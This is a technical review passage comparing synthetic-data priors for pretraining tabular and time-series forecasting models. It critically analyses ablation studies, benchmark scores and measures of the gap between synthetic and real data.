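The most direct way to measure how much a synthetic prior matters is to train the same network on several priors and test each version on the same real datasets. For a fair comparison, each version also needs the same number of training datasets, of similar size, and training settings that do not favour any one prior. Four studies from 2025 and 2026, one on time series and three on tables, come close to this. The choice of prior made a large difference in all four. It is less clear which features of a prior are responsible, because each study either falls short of a fair comparison in some way or relies on very small differences.

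### Three generators for time series

Oreshkin and colleagues trained three networks on data from SarSim0, then repeated the training with two older generators, KernelSynth (random combinations of Gaussian-process kernels) and ForecastPFN (trend times seasonal pattern times noise). The networks have quite different architectures. NBEATS consists of fully connected layers, PatchTST is a transformer that reads a series in short segments, and the third uses the small version of the *Chronos* architecture, which processes a series much as a language model processes text.

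They tested every version on two benchmarks without updating the weights. GIFT-Eval has 23 datasets from seven domains, with time steps ranging from ten seconds to a year. M-series combines data from four older forecasting competitions and has about 105,000 series, mostly yearly, quarterly and monthly figures from business and economics.

The main score, sCRPS, measures the quality of the whole forecast distribution. It averages the pinball loss over many quantiles and scales it by the size of the values, and lower is better. A second score, MASE, uses only the errors of a single best-guess forecast. GIFT-Eval divides both by the score of a seasonal forecast that repeats the value from one season earlier, so a score of 1 means no better than that forecast. The table gives sCRPS. Its M-series numbers are smaller because they are not divided in this way.

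| Network | GIFT-Eval: SarSim0 | KernelSynth | ForecastPFN | M-series: SarSim0 | KernelSynth | ForecastPFN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NBEATS | 0.602 | 0.686 | 1.070 | 0.096 | 0.116 | 0.113 |
| PatchTST | 0.573 | 0.702 | 1.060 | 0.097 | 0.119 | 0.105 |
| Chronos | 0.608 | 0.688 | 1.283 | 0.100 | 0.113 | 0.118 |

SarSim0 gave the best score in all six comparisons. For NBEATS and PatchTST, it also beat both other generators in each of GIFT-Eval's seven domains. The generator mattered more than the architecture. Among the networks trained on SarSim0, GIFT-Eval scores differed by at most 0.035, but switching from SarSim0 to KernelSynth worsened the score by at least 0.080. One of NBEATS's ten blocks, trained on SarSim0, scored 0.643, better than any of the three full networks trained on KernelSynth.

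ForecastPFN did far worse than KernelSynth on GIFT-Eval, but slightly better on M-series with two of the three networks. This reversal is suspicious because both benchmarks include the yearly and quarterly series of M4, the largest of the four competitions. On those series in GIFT-Eval, NBEATS trained on ForecastPFN has two to three times the sCRPS of NBEATS trained on KernelSynth. Yet the same series make up nearly half of M-series, where the two generators perform about equally. Oreshkin and colleagues do not discuss the discrepancy, so the comparison with KernelSynth deserves more weight.

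KernelSynth had two disadvantages, however. It generates series so slowly that the researchers could store only 10 million. They generated SarSim0's series during training, about one billion for NBEATS and two billion for PatchTST, so in runs of equal length each KernelSynth series would repeat 100 to 200 times. The stored series were also only 1,024 steps long. NBEATS and PatchTST forecast 512 steps from up to 4,096 past values, but a KernelSynth series that includes a full forecast window has only 512 past values.

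The Chronos network provides a check on the second handicap, short series, because it takes only 512 past values as input. Training on SarSim0 still lowered its score by 12%, the same as for NBEATS, so short series can't explain the whole gap. Training on only 10 million SarSim0 series would similarly check the effect of the number of series, but the paper reports no such run. Speed is arguably a legitimate advantage, since a developer with fixed computing time gets far more series from SarSim0. On that view, the experiment compares generators at equal computing time, and Gaussian-process series may be just as good for training when there are enough of them.

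Ablations of SarSim0, which remove one part at a time, avoid both problems because every version can produce unlimited series of the same length. The table shows the results for NBEATS, with a classical method in the last row for comparison.

| Training data for NBEATS | GIFT-Eval sCRPS | GIFT-Eval MASE | M-series sCRPS | M-series MASE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full SarSim0 | 0.602 | 0.849 | 0.096 | 0.869 |
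| Without the noise stage | 0.609 | 0.856 | 0.096 | 0.860 |
| Without combined fast and slow series | 0.655 | 0.913 | 0.104 | 0.941 |
| Single SARIMA series only | 0.672 | 0.940 | 0.101 | 0.891 |
| None (AutoARIMA, fitted to each test series) | 0.912 | 1.074 | 0.096 | 0.843 |

Most of SarSim0's advantage comes from combining a fast series with a slow one. When trained on single SARIMA series, NBEATS scored 0.672 on GIFT-Eval, only slightly better than its 0.686 with KernelSynth, even though the SARIMA run used about 100 times as many different series. The simulator's exact numerical settings matter much less. In ten further runs with different numbers of past values and shocks in the SARIMA formula or a different range of poles, the scores stayed between 0.598 and 0.604.

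The effect of the noise stage depended on training length. After 250,000 steps, PatchTST scored 0.102 on M-series with the noise stage and 0.096 without it. After 500,000 steps with noise, it scored 0.097. More training removed nearly all of the harm to forecasts of these series, so the shorter experiment alone would have overstated the harm from noise in the prior.

### Networks that beat the classical method behind their data

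AutoARIMA, in the last row of the table, searches for the SARIMA model that best fits a given series and forecasts with it. Because SARIMA processes also generate SarSim0's data, Oreshkin and colleagues call AutoARIMA the teacher and the trained networks its students. On GIFT-Eval, the student trained only on single SARIMA series scored 0.672, far better than AutoARIMA's 0.912. On M-series, AutoARIMA scored slightly better than that student.

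The network trained on the true continuations of simulated series, not on AutoARIMA's forecasts, so comparing AutoARIMA to a teacher is somewhat misleading. The best forecast for such a series averages over all the SARIMA processes that could have produced its past values, whereas AutoARIMA selects one. Suppose two processes fit a series equally well, and one leads to a next value of 100 and the other to 120. Choosing one of them gives an error of 0 or 20, so the mean squared error is 200. Forecasting 110 gives an error of 10 either way, so the mean squared error is 100. A network could therefore beat AutoARIMA even on series that come from a SARIMA process, without having learned anything beyond its prior.

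Averaging can't be the main reason for the gap on GIFT-Eval, though. It should help most on short series, because many processes fit a short series about equally well, but NBEATS beat AutoARIMA on hourly series and not on yearly ones. On yearly series, which average 37 values, AutoARIMA scored 0.948 and NBEATS trained on the full SarSim0 scored 0.963. On hourly series, which are usually much longer, the scores were 0.903 and 0.546. AutoARIMA did worst at the longest horizons, scoring 1.152 against 0.574 for NBEATS.

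A fitted SARIMA model makes long forecasts by feeding its own predictions back in as inputs, so a small error in a coefficient can grow over hundreds of steps. NBEATS outputs 512 steps at once, and its training penalised errors at every step. If this difference explains the result, the result is as much evidence of AutoARIMA's weakness on long, high-frequency series as of the strength of synthetic training. It is still useful in practice, because training on a prior made only of simple linear processes can produce a better forecaster than fitting those processes to each real series.

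### Testing priors on one another

In *MITRA*, Zhang, Maddix and colleagues (2025) looked for rules for choosing which priors to mix for tabular data. They trained six networks of the same design, each on a different prior. One prior consisted of random SCMs, and the other five used decision trees or ensembles of trees to label rows. Four of the tree priors fit a standard tree method to random labels and use the fitted model as the function. The fifth, which the researchers call a directly sampled forest, draws its splits at random without fitting anything.

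They then tested each network on 100 new tables from each prior, with 800 context rows and 200 query rows per table, and on 66 real classification datasets from the TabRepo benchmark. The score was ROC AUC, the probability that a classifier ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

The researchers judge a prior by three criteria. Performance is how well a network trained on that prior alone scores on real data. Diversity is high when such a network scores low even on new tables from its own prior, which suggests that the tables vary too much to learn easily. Distinctiveness is high when networks trained on other priors score low on tables from this one. To extend a mixture, the researchers test the networks from the current mixture on tables from each candidate prior, record the highest score for each candidate, and add the candidate for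 which that score is lowest.

The table shows the relevant numbers for a mixture that starts with SCMs. "Specialist" means the network trained on the prior in that row.

| Prior | Specialist on its own prior | SCM network on this prior | Specialist on real data | Half SCMs, half this prior, on real data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SCMs | 0.830 | 0.830 | 0.857 | 0.857 |
| Extra trees | 0.871 | 0.751 | 0.847 | 0.866 |
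| Gradient boosting | 0.971 | 0.892 | 0.843 | 0.859 |
| Single decision tree | 0.951 | 0.876 | 0.839 | 0.861 |
| Random forest | 0.761 | 0.708 | 0.831 | 0.858 |
| Directly sampled forest | 0.984 | 0.960 | 0.849 | 0.862 |

The criteria succeed most clearly with extra trees, which are tree ensembles with randomly chosen split points. On tables generated by extra trees, the SCM network scored only 0.751, compared with 0.871 for the extra-tree network, so SCM training leaves out something that these tables require. The gap was small on SCM tables, where the extra-tree network scored 0.805 and the SCM network 0.830. Mixing the two priors raised the real-data score from 0.857 to 0.866, the largest gain from any single addition.

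But a low score doesn't always mean that adding the prior would help. If a generator labelled its rows by coin flips, every network would score 0.5 on its tables, and by these definitions it would be the most diverse and most distinctive prior possible. Random forests have a milder version of this problem. The SCM network scores only 0.708 on their tables, which makes them the most distinctive candidate listed. Their specialist does little better, at 0.761, so much of the difficulty is probably noise that no training can overcome. Adding random forests to SCMs gained almost nothing on real data.

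It would make more sense to measure how far the SCM network falls short of the specialist. The shortfall is 0.120 for extra trees, 0.079 for gradient boosting, 0.075 for single trees, 0.053 for random forests and 0.024 for directly sampled forests. This measure correctly puts extra trees first and random forests near the bottom, but it still fails for directly sampled forests. The SCM network already predicts these almost perfectly, yet they were the second-best partner for SCMs.

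The specialists' scores on real data predict the mixtures' results better than any of these measures, none of which requires real data. Ranking the five tree priors by the fourth column gives nearly the same order as ranking them by the fifth, with only adjacent priors swapped.

Larger mixtures brought little further improvement. SCMs, extra trees and gradient boosting together scored 0.870, and all six priors scored 0.868. Zhang and colleagues still used all six for their final model, Mitra, partly because the wider mixture did better with few labelled rows. Score differences this small are hard to interpret. The researchers give confidence intervals for their rankings but count ten splits of the same dataset as independent evidence, which makes the intervals too narrow.

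One result in this series is inconsistent with exact Bayesian prediction. Adding directly sampled forests to the mixture of SCMs and extra trees lowered ROC AUC from 0.866 to 0.860 and raised the log loss from 0.398 to 0.410 nats per row. SCMs kept half of the prior weight, and the share of extra trees fell from a half to a quarter. By the earlier bound for mixtures, this change in weights can raise an exact predictor's total loss on any table by at most 0.69 nats. An increase of 0.012 nats per row exceeds that limit after 58 rows. The decline must therefore come from the trained network or from chance differences between training runs. Adding a component to a mixture can raise the loss much more in practice than in theory.

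### Realism added one part at a time

To isolate the effect of the prior, Bouadi and colleagues trained a small network, nanoTabPFN, separately on 40,000 datasets from each prior, with identical settings and 512 to 1,024 rows per dataset. They then tested each trained network on 21 classification datasets from the TabArena benchmark and 31 from an older collection, OpenML-CC18.

Their own prior, O'PRIOR, starts from basic SCMs, which use one kind of function throughout each table. Three parts can be added: hybrid SCMs, which mix kinds of function in one graph; a realism module, which adds heavy tails, missing values and wrong labels; and a shift module, which makes query rows differ from context rows.

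The researchers conclude that these parts contribute independently and are not interchangeable in their effects. Readers can check this conclusion against the researchers' ROC AUC scores, grouped here by whether the prior included hybrid SCMs.

| Added to basic SCMs | TabArena, no hybrids | TabArena, with hybrids | OpenML-CC18, no hybrids | OpenML-CC18, with hybrids |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.788 | 0.832 | 0.741 | 0.831 |
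| Strong realism | 0.832 | 0.830 | 0.813 | 0.801 |
| Shift | 0.801 | 0.819 | 0.781 | 0.806 |

Both modules raise the score on both benchmarks when the prior has no hybrids, realism by a lot, but lower it when hybrids are included. On TabArena, hybrids alone add 0.044 to the basic prior and realism alone adds 0.043. If these gains added up, the combination would score about 0.876, but it scored 0.830, no more than either achieved alone. By this measure, hybrids and realism are close to interchangeable.

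On TabArena, adding realism to a prior with hybrids lowered ROC AUC but raised accuracy from 0.830 to 0.837. It also raised the F1 score, which gives rare classes more influence. On OpenML-CC18, all three metrics fell. The study gives no error bars, so the 0.003 drop in ROC AUC on TabArena could easily be chance, though the 0.030 drop on OpenML-CC18 is less likely to be.

A prior that combines all the parts and gradually moves from easy tables to harder ones scored 0.819 on TabArena and 0.825 on OpenML-CC18. Basic SCMs with hybrids did better on both. Bouadi and colleagues attribute these results to limited training. They argue that 40,000 datasets are too few for the network to learn to handle the most varied tables, but that it would benefit from these tables if it trained longer. They did not test this, but PatchTST's results with noise make it plausible.

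Other results in the same study suggest that the budget was too small even for some simpler priors. With the prior of the first TabPFN, the network reached a ROC AUC of 0.519 on OpenML-CC18, barely above chance. Hollmann and colleagues had trained TabPFN itself on about 230 times as many datasets. The researchers also fitted a logistic regression to the network's internal representations of seven real datasets to see how much information about the classes they contained. As a control, they did the same with an untrained network with random weights. The table shows the last-layer accuracy for three of the datasets.

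| Training prior | Vehicle | Ionosphere | Segment |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (random weights) | 0.39 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| First TabPFN | 0.33 | 0.57 | 0.31 |
| TabICLv2 | 0.40 | 0.73 | 0.53 |
| Full O'PRIOR | 0.67 | 0.88 | 0.83 |

After training on the first TabPFN's prior, the representations were less useful than random ones on all three datasets. TabICLv2's prior left them about where they started, even though the same prior, with a different architecture and about 35 million datasets, produced one of the strongest tabular models. (On the other four datasets, the four networks were much closer together, and on a breast cancer dataset the untrained network reached 0.98.)

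The experiment is therefore good evidence about which priors a small network can learn from quickly, but weaker evidence about which prior would be best for a full-size model. Zhang and colleagues found that Mitra's accuracy on real data levelled off only after about 37 million datasets, more than 900 times the number each network received here.

### Swapping the prior and the architecture

Qu and colleagues compared priors at a scale closer to that of finished models. Each ablation run trained on about 18 million synthetic datasets, in 280,000 steps of 64 datasets each. They scored the networks on 60 real validation datasets, using up to 2,048 labelled rows from each.

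When trained on the prior of its predecessor, TabICL, the TabICLv2 architecture performed worse than the published TabICL model throughout training, and its loss on the real datasets rose in the second half. Singer's teaching model had shown a similar decline on molecules. In both cases, the network probably first learned general prediction strategies and later adapted to details of the prior that real data do not share.

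They also tried the reverse, training the old architecture on the new prior, but this only matched the published TabICL. The new prior therefore brought no visible gain without the new architecture, which had itself done poorly without the new prior. Of all the changes in the study, replacing the prior had the largest effect. The next three, two in the architecture and one in the optimiser, each made a difference of about 100 Elo points (Elo is a rating based on pairwise comparisons, and a lead of 100 points means winning about 64% of them). Removing the filter for tables without signal made a smaller difference.

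Qu and colleagues suggest that their architecture needs a varied prior to generalise, and that the older architecture cannot make use of the extra variety. The experiment is consistent with this explanation but does not rule out others. They had chosen the new architecture and its training settings by testing options on real validation data, presumably with the new prior, which may have put the old prior at a disadvantage.

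The old architecture's result is also hard to interpret because it is compared with a published model, TabICL, instead of a matched run. TabICL's pretraining used about 83 million datasets, more than four times the ablation's 18 million, so matching it might count in favour of the new prior. The version of TabICL in the paper's benchmark comparisons had also received further training on an early form of the new prior. If the ablation uses the same version, the score that the old architecture matched already includes part of the new prior's benefit. Training the old architecture on the old prior for the same 280,000 steps would settle this.

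Zhang and colleagues call Mitra's mixture of priors model-agnostic because it also worked with a simpler architecture, in which each row of the table is a single item. Without fine-tuning or averaging over several passes, that network had an average rank of 3.7 among six entries, compared with 3.8 for the first TabPFN and 3.9 for another model of the same type. This advantage is very small, and the three models also differed in how they were trained. TabICLv2's prior gives a stronger reason to doubt that a prior's benefits carry over between architectures. The TabICLv2 architecture did far better with this prior than with TabICL's, but the older TabICL architecture showed no visible gain from it, and in nanoTabPFN it scored slightly below basic SCMs on OpenML-CC18. A ranking of priors may therefore hold only for the architecture and training length used in the comparison.

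### How real data enters through the choice of prior

None of the networks in these comparisons trained on real rows, but real data still influenced their priors. The most direct case is Mitra, for which Zhang and colleagues compared 21 single priors and mixtures on 66 TabRepo datasets, then reused those datasets in their final evaluation. Those datasets make up nearly half of the 137 in the combined classification benchmark.

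Picking one of 21 options conveys at most 4.4 bits about the benchmark, which is far too little to store its labels, but it can still inflate the score. If all 21 priors were equally good and their average ROC AUCs varied by chance with a standard deviation of 0.003, the highest score would be about 0.006 too high on average. Several of the gains from adding a prior are no larger than that. Mitra is less exposed to this bias because the mixture chosen for it was not the one with the highest score.

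Developers also copy features they have noticed in real data. Qu and colleagues saw that categorical columns in the same real table often have the same number of categories, so they made their generator reproduce this. Oreshkin and colleagues chose pairs of seasonal periods such as 24 and 7, or 7 and 52, because hourly data often have daily and weekly cycles, and daily data often have weekly and yearly ones. These patterns apply to most data that users will bring, so using them doesn't give a model an unfair advantage on a particular benchmark. But the good results of synthetic training still depend partly on people who have looked at many real datasets.

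The O'PRIOR scores allow a rough test of whether a variant chosen on one set of real datasets also does well on another. Of the nine variants, hybrid SCMs alone had the highest ROC AUC on TabArena, at 0.834. On OpenML-CC18, that variant scored 0.823, only 0.009 below the best. The nine variants rank in broadly the same order on both benchmarks, with a rank correlation of 0.83.

The two benchmarks that agree are both collections of ordinary classification tables, and Bouadi and colleagues point out that neither tests shifts between context and query very well. Once hybrids are in the prior, adding the shift module lowers the average score on both, so a developer who follows the scores would leave it out. A lender whose applicants change from year to year might need a model trained on the kind of table the module produces, and could not learn from either benchmark that such tables were missing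 from the prior.

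## Measurements of the distance between synthetic and real data

Comparing synthetic tables directly with real ones can show what a prior leaves out, and it doesn't require training a model. Davies, Silva Filho and Ajmeri (2026), in *Mind the Gap?*, made the most thorough comparison so far. They found that the synthetic tables used to train TabICL look very unlike real ones, and that this seems to have little effect on how well TabICL predicts. The evidence for the gap is strong, but the evidence that it has little effect on prediction is weaker.

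They chose the prior of the first TabICL because its code and default settings are public. For real data they used 384 tables that other researchers had selected from the data-science site Kaggle to train a model, and T4, a large collection of tables from web pages and GitHub.

### Describing a table with 70 numbers

Two tables rarely have the same columns, so they usually can't be compared cell by cell. Davies and colleagues therefore reduce each table to 70 numbers. Sixty describe the average shape of the columns' histograms and how much that shape varies. The other ten are simple summaries, such as the number of columns, the share that are categorical, the average skewness, and how strongly the columns correlate.

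They then train a classifier to tell real tables from synthetic ones using these numbers, and score it by ROC AUC. A score near chance (0.5) is good for the prior. As a check, they also use the classifier to tell apart two separate samples from the same collection, and it scores between 0.498 and 0.501.

Their other measure is coverage, the share of real tables that lie near synthetic ones. They compute each synthetic table's average distance to its five nearest synthetic neighbours and set a threshold that 95% of these averages fall within. A real table is covered if its average distance to the five nearest synthetic tables is within that threshold. They also swap the roles to measure the share of synthetic tables that lie near real ones.

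The actual results look much like what we would see if real tables were spread evenly over a square and synthetic tables filled one corner covering a tenth of its area. About 10% of the real tables would then lie near synthetic ones, while almost all the synthetic tables would lie near real ones.

| Features compared | ROC AUC, synthetic against web | Web data near synthetic | Kaggle data near synthetic | Synthetic data near web |
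|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 70 | 0.9997 | 9% | 16% | 99% |
| The 60 histogram features | 0.9985 | 16% | 24% | 98% |
| Nine simple summaries | 0.9991 | 9% | 27% | 93% |
| Histograms of single columns | 0.977 | 25% | 42% | 99% |
| Histograms of correlations | 0.988 | 19% | 28% | 100% |

In Davies and colleagues' results, coverage of the Kaggle data exceeds 25% on three of the five feature sets and reaches 42% on one. This does not quite support the statement in their conclusion that coverage of real tables is "consistently below 25%". The 50% limit they give elsewhere in the paper for columns and correlations is correct, and still leaves a large gap between synthetic and real data.

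The classifier's score and the coverage figure measure different things. If the 9% of web tables near synthetic ones had been indistinguishable from them, the classifier could have done no better than chance on those tables, and its AUC could not have exceeded about 0.956. The AUC was 0.9997, so even the nearby tables must differ from synthetic ones in some consistent way.

But a consistent difference does not necessarily matter for prediction. The same classifier separates the web tables from the Kaggle tables with an AUC of 0.91, although both sets are real and each covers most of the other. 97% of Kaggle tables lie near web tables, and 83% of web tables lie near Kaggle tables. Coverage is therefore a better measure of what a prior leaves out, although the exact percentage depends heavily on the features.

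The histograms contributed most to the classifier's success. In the middle bins, TabICL's synthetic columns have consistently lower values than real ones and vary little. Some of the measured gap may also come from the feature definitions. A column counts as categorical if fewer than 20% of its values are distinct, so a column with 80 different ages is numerical in a table of 300 rows but categorical in a table of 3,000. The features therefore depend on table length, although they are not supposed to.

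### More than 86,000 settings of one generator

Davies and colleagues tested whether TabICL's developers had chosen poor settings for the generator. About ten settings matter here, including the maximum number of classes, the probability of a categorical column, and whether the functions in the graph are neural networks, trees or a mixture. After two automated searches failed to find better values, the researchers tried more than 86,000 combinations. For each combination, they generated 200 tables, with numbers of columns matched to the real data, and trained a new classifier.

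No combination brought the AUC below 0.95. With 1,000 tables generated from each of the five best combinations, the AUC went back up to about 0.999, and between 6% and 13% of web tables lay near synthetic ones. A further search that also considered coverage reached 22% coverage, more than double the default's 9%, but with an AUC of 0.997.

They conclude that the mismatch is a structural limitation of the prior that tuning cannot fix. This is reasonable for the generator as written, but the search did not change the generator's basic kinds of function or how it processes columns. The search also tested only one combination of settings at a time. A mixture of many settings could cover more real tables than any single setting does, because a real table counts as covered once it has a few synthetic neighbours.

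### Distance and relative performance

If the gap between synthetic and real data mattered, we would expect TabICL to do worse, relative to other methods, on tables far from its prior. Davies and colleagues tested this on the classification datasets in the TALENT benchmark. On each dataset, they ranked TabICL against eight other methods, including three kinds of boosted trees and AutoGluon, a system that combines many models. They then correlated TabICL's rank with the dataset's distance from its five nearest synthetic tables.

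They measured distance with their own features and with TabICL's embeddings, the vectors it computes internally for columns and rows. A positive correlation in the table below means that TabICL ranked worse on more distant datasets.

| Distance measured with | Benchmark tables near synthetic ones | Correlation with rank | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 70 features | 17% | 0.084 | 0.28 |
| Column histograms | 24% | 0.103 | 0.19 |
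| Correlation histograms | 31% | 0.145 | 0.17 |
| TabICL's column embeddings | 23% | 0.125 | 0.11 |
| TabICL's row embeddings | 66% | 0.138 | 0.08 |
| Both embeddings | 60% | 0.138 | 0.08 |

None of these correlations is statistically significant. Davies and colleagues also compared TabICL's AUC with the average and the best AUC of the methods on each dataset, and those correlations were even closer to zero, with mixed signs. Adjusting for the number of rows and columns and for class balance changed little, and they found no clear trend on the smaller TabArena benchmark either. They infer that coverage of real data is not the main reason TabICL generalises.

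This result is surprising, but the test was not very sensitive. Davies and colleagues calculate that with 200 datasets they would probably have detected a correlation above 0.2. The published correlations and p-values imply that most of the comparisons used only about 165 datasets, and the one with correlation histograms about 90, which raises that threshold to roughly 0.22 and 0.29. For the row embeddings, a 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.02 to 0.28, which is compatible with either no effect or a moderate one. All six correlations with rank are in the direction of worse performance on real datasets farther from the synthetic data, but this is only weak evidence of an effect because the six share the same datasets and rankings.

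The choice of benchmark makes an effect of distance harder to detect. TALENT contains tables selected as suitable prediction problems, so it probably lacks the most unusual tables that users might bring. A narrow range of distances weakens any correlation. If the true correlation across all tables were 0.3, and distances in the benchmark were half as spread out, the expected correlation in the benchmark would be about 0.16, which is too small for this study to detect reliably.

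Davies and colleagues regard the result with TabICL's own embeddings as their strongest evidence, since the network bases its predictions on them. But 66% of the benchmark tables lie near synthetic ones in the row embeddings, compared with 17% on the 70 features. Most of the gap has disappeared in this space, which leaves less variation to relate to performance. The gap may shrink because TabICL maps unfamiliar columns to familiar representations, which would help explain why it copes with them. The embeddings may also lose differences that matter.

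A more basic limitation is that these distances capture little about how the label depends on the columns. The 70 features describe the columns and their correlations with one another, and TabICL computes its row embeddings before it uses the labels. A table can have very odd histograms but a simple rule for the label, or ordinary columns but a rule that the prior never produces. According to the theory, the second kind of table should cause lasting errors. The study suggests that, for this one prior, unrealistic columns do little harm on curated tables, but it does not show that a prior can safely leave out the real function.

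### Two explanations and how to separate them

Davies and colleagues offer two possible reasons why the gap seems harmless. First, the labelled rows in the context may correct for an unrealistic prior. This is true for exact prediction when the prior only gives the real mechanism too little weight, because the total extra loss is then bounded. Second, training on causal graphs and trees may teach the network broadly useful ways of making predictions, whether or not the individual columns look real. They lean towards the second explanation but call it a conjecture.

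They also describe an experiment that could separate the two but was too expensive for them to run. They would train TabICL on two altered priors. The matched-column prior would keep the causal graphs but start them from values distributed like real columns. The scrambled-graph prior would keep realistic columns but shuffle the graph's edges, which breaks the dependencies between variables.

If performance depends on causal structure, distance should remain unrelated to performance under the matched-column prior but become related to it under the scrambled-graph prior. If the network uses the context to correct for the difference between synthetic and real data, distance should be unrelated to performance under both priors. If distance is related to performance under both, the network would need the original combination.

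The proposed outcome measure has a weakness. A network trained on scrambled graphs might predict badly on every table, near or far, and its performance would then still be unrelated to distance. The experiment should also compare the networks' average accuracy, which tests more directly whether causal structure helps. A first version could save compute by using the small network that Bouadi and colleagues used for their twelve priors, although its results may not hold for TabICL.

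### Does a more realistic prior help?

Davies and colleagues kept one prior fixed and compared different tables. Developers usually face the reverse question of whether a more realistic prior would improve predictions on the same tables.

In *Towards Evaluating Data Priors for Tabular Foundation Models*, Türkmen, Kaya and colleagues (2026) trained the same small network separately on nine synthetic priors and on two collections of tasks built from real OpenML tables, using 250,000 tasks each time. Their summary of a prior includes several properties of the labels that the 70 features leave out, such as how much information each column carries about the label and how well a linear classifier fits it.

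A synthetic prior's similarity to real data was a poor predictor of how well a network trained on it scored on 16 TabArena datasets. A prior that labels rows with random neural networks was among the closest to the real collections, and training on it gave an average ROC AUC of 0.852. A prior that labels rows with a nearest-neighbour model was among the least similar, yet training on it gave 0.846. The best synthetic priors reached about 0.865.

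The two collections of real data are an even clearer counterexample. In one, the network always had to predict the column that each dataset's creators chose as the label, and the average was 0.781, the worst of all eleven. In the other, it had to predict a random column, and the average rose to 0.844. The two collections are similar by the researchers' statistics. The researchers suggest that random labels helped because the number of real tables was limited, so always using the usual label produced many nearly identical problems. If so, varied but unrealistic tasks can be better training data than repetitive real ones.

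At least one measurable property, the number of columns relative to rows, seemed to matter. With 200 rows per table, raising the number of columns from 10 to 30 or 50 usually made the predictions worse. The benchmark tables have far fewer columns per row than those wide synthetic tables.

Peroni, Le and Sheinin (2026), in *RAD-TFM*, found more direct support for realism. They described tables by their layout, their geometry and how easily standard methods learn them, then searched for a mixture of generator settings that matched a collection of real tables on these measures. The search over single settings could not test such a mixture. They then continued training the 2025 version of TabPFN on data from the mixture, with fewer than 100,000 extra synthetic datasets in any run.

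Matching alone raised the average AUC from 0.8780 to 0.8819 across 236 datasets, a small but statistically significant gain. Part of that gain could come from the extra training rather than realism, since a version without matching, which concentrated on synthetic tables where TabPFN trailed other methods, reached 0.8818. Combining the two approaches gave 0.8851. The combined result is better evidence for matching, because both it and the unmatched version had extra training on difficult tables.

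Peroni and colleagues' clearest example is a set of foreign-exchange tables with strong patterns over time. The original generators did not model time and covered these tables poorly, and the extra training brought no improvement. After they added a generator with time-dependent mechanisms, the match improved and the AUC rose modestly. The measured gap pointed to a missing mechanism that was relevant to the labels, which is presumably why narrowing it helped.

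### Resemblance scores for O'PRIOR

Bouadi and colleagues also measured how closely tables from O'PRIOR and from TabICLv2's prior resemble four real datasets. They repeated the comparison ten times, each time sampling 50 synthetic tables from each prior and computing two scores that equal 1 for a perfect match.

The marginal score compares the distribution of values pooled from all columns with that of the real dataset. It equals exp(−W), where W is the Wasserstein distance, the average distance the values of one distribution must move to turn it into the other. The correlation score does the same for the eigenvalues of the correlation matrices, which show how much of the variation a few shared directions account for. It equals exp(−5W), where the factor of 5 brings the two scores into a similar range. The combined score is the square root of their product.

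The last column below shows the combined score recalculated from the published averages without the factor of 5. Each cell gives the value for O'PRIOR first and TabICLv2 second.

| Real dataset | Marginal | Correlation | Combined | Combined, without the factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity | 0.979 / 0.995 | 0.795 / 0.760 | 0.882 / 0.870 | 0.967 / 0.970 |
| Diabetes | 0.974 / 0.988 | 0.745 / 0.710 | 0.852 / 0.838 | 0.958 / 0.961 |
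| Customer churn | 0.971 / 0.985 | 0.910 / 0.887 | 0.940 / 0.934 | 0.976 / 0.981 |
| Home Credit | 0.957 / 0.968 | 0.941 / 0.906 | 0.949 / 0.937 | 0.972 / 0.974 |

O'PRIOR has the higher combined score on all four datasets, but TabICLv2 would lead on all four without the correlation factor, so the overall ranking depends on how much weight correlations receive. The scores support only the narrower conclusion that O'PRIOR's correlations are somewhat more realistic and TabICLv2's individual values are slightly more realistic.

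Bouadi and colleagues discount TabICLv2's lead on marginals, arguing that it produces tables in a fixed format, which makes pooled values more stable. This argument is not convincing, because the number of columns in TabICLv2's tables also varies widely.

Marginal scores of 0.97 to 0.99 can be consistent with the near-perfect classifier in *Mind the Gap?*. That study examined an earlier TabICL prior, and its classifier takes one table at a time, whereas the marginal scores pool values across tables. Pooling hides differences between individual tables. If half of a prior's tables are strongly skewed to the left and half to the right, the pooled values can look symmetrical even though no single table does. The classifier would detect the skew in the individual tables.

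### Real series unlike the simulated ones

Time-series researchers have mostly compared synthetic and real data by plotting both and looking for overlap. Oreshkin and colleagues used UMAP, which places similar items close together in two dimensions, to plot 48,000 stretches of real monthly series from the M4 competition alongside 384,000 simulated stretches from the SARIMA core of SarSim0. The simulated series clustered by seasonal period, and the real series overlapped with some of these clusters.

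Moroshan and colleagues made a similar map for TempoPFN's generators and three real benchmarks. They report a silhouette score of −0.054. This score runs from −1 to 1 and is near 0 when two groups overlap.

These measurements do not show that simulated series are more realistic than simulated tables. A two-dimensional map discards most of the differences between series, and a classifier could still separate the groups when the silhouette score is near zero. TabICL's tables might also look fairly realistic on a suitable map. Training the same kind of classifier on series would allow a fairer comparison.

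Oreshkin and colleagues also looked for real series that their simulator misses. They fitted an outlier detector to the positions of simulated series on the map, so real series got the most extreme scores where simulated ones were sparse. The most extreme cases were mostly the level shifts, changes of slope and isolated spikes mentioned earlier, especially downward spikes. Others had calendar effects that a fixed seasonal period cannot represent, such as Easter sales, which fall in March in some years and April in others.

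The same kinds of series stood out when the researchers replaced the basic SARIMA series with SarSim0's full output, and again when they used a different mapping method. The extra stages of SarSim0 therefore did not fill these gaps. The analysis cannot measure how common such series are, because it labels the most extreme 5% as novel no matter how good the simulator is. But unlike a single distance score, it gives developers a specific list of features to add.

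Adding them may or may not improve forecasts. Nagpal and colleagues also distinguish how closely synthetic data resembles real data from how useful it is for training, and leave the connection between the two to future work. A simple first test would be to compare a model's errors on the series the detector flags with its errors on the rest.

A model's accuracy on simulated series may not predict its accuracy on real series with similar features. *Foundation or Formula?* (2026) compares classical forecasting methods with Google's TimesFM-3, which was not trained on synthetic data alone. Its simulated test series covered 76% of a sample of M4 monthly series, by a measure based on four features, including the strength of trend and seasonality. For each real series, the researchers predicted TimesFM-3's accuracy relative to AutoARIMA's from its relative accuracy on the ten most similar simulated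 series. The predictions had a rank correlation of only 0.06 with the actual results and were no better than predicting the same value for every series.

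## Benchmark results on real tables, time series and design problems

By late 2026, models pretrained only on synthetic tables led the main leaderboards for tabular prediction, far ahead of tuned decision trees. In forecasting, synthetic-only models performed nearly as well as the best models, but the strongest forecaster in a May 2026 comparison was also trained on real series. Results on design and optimisation problems are encouraging but come from far fewer tests.

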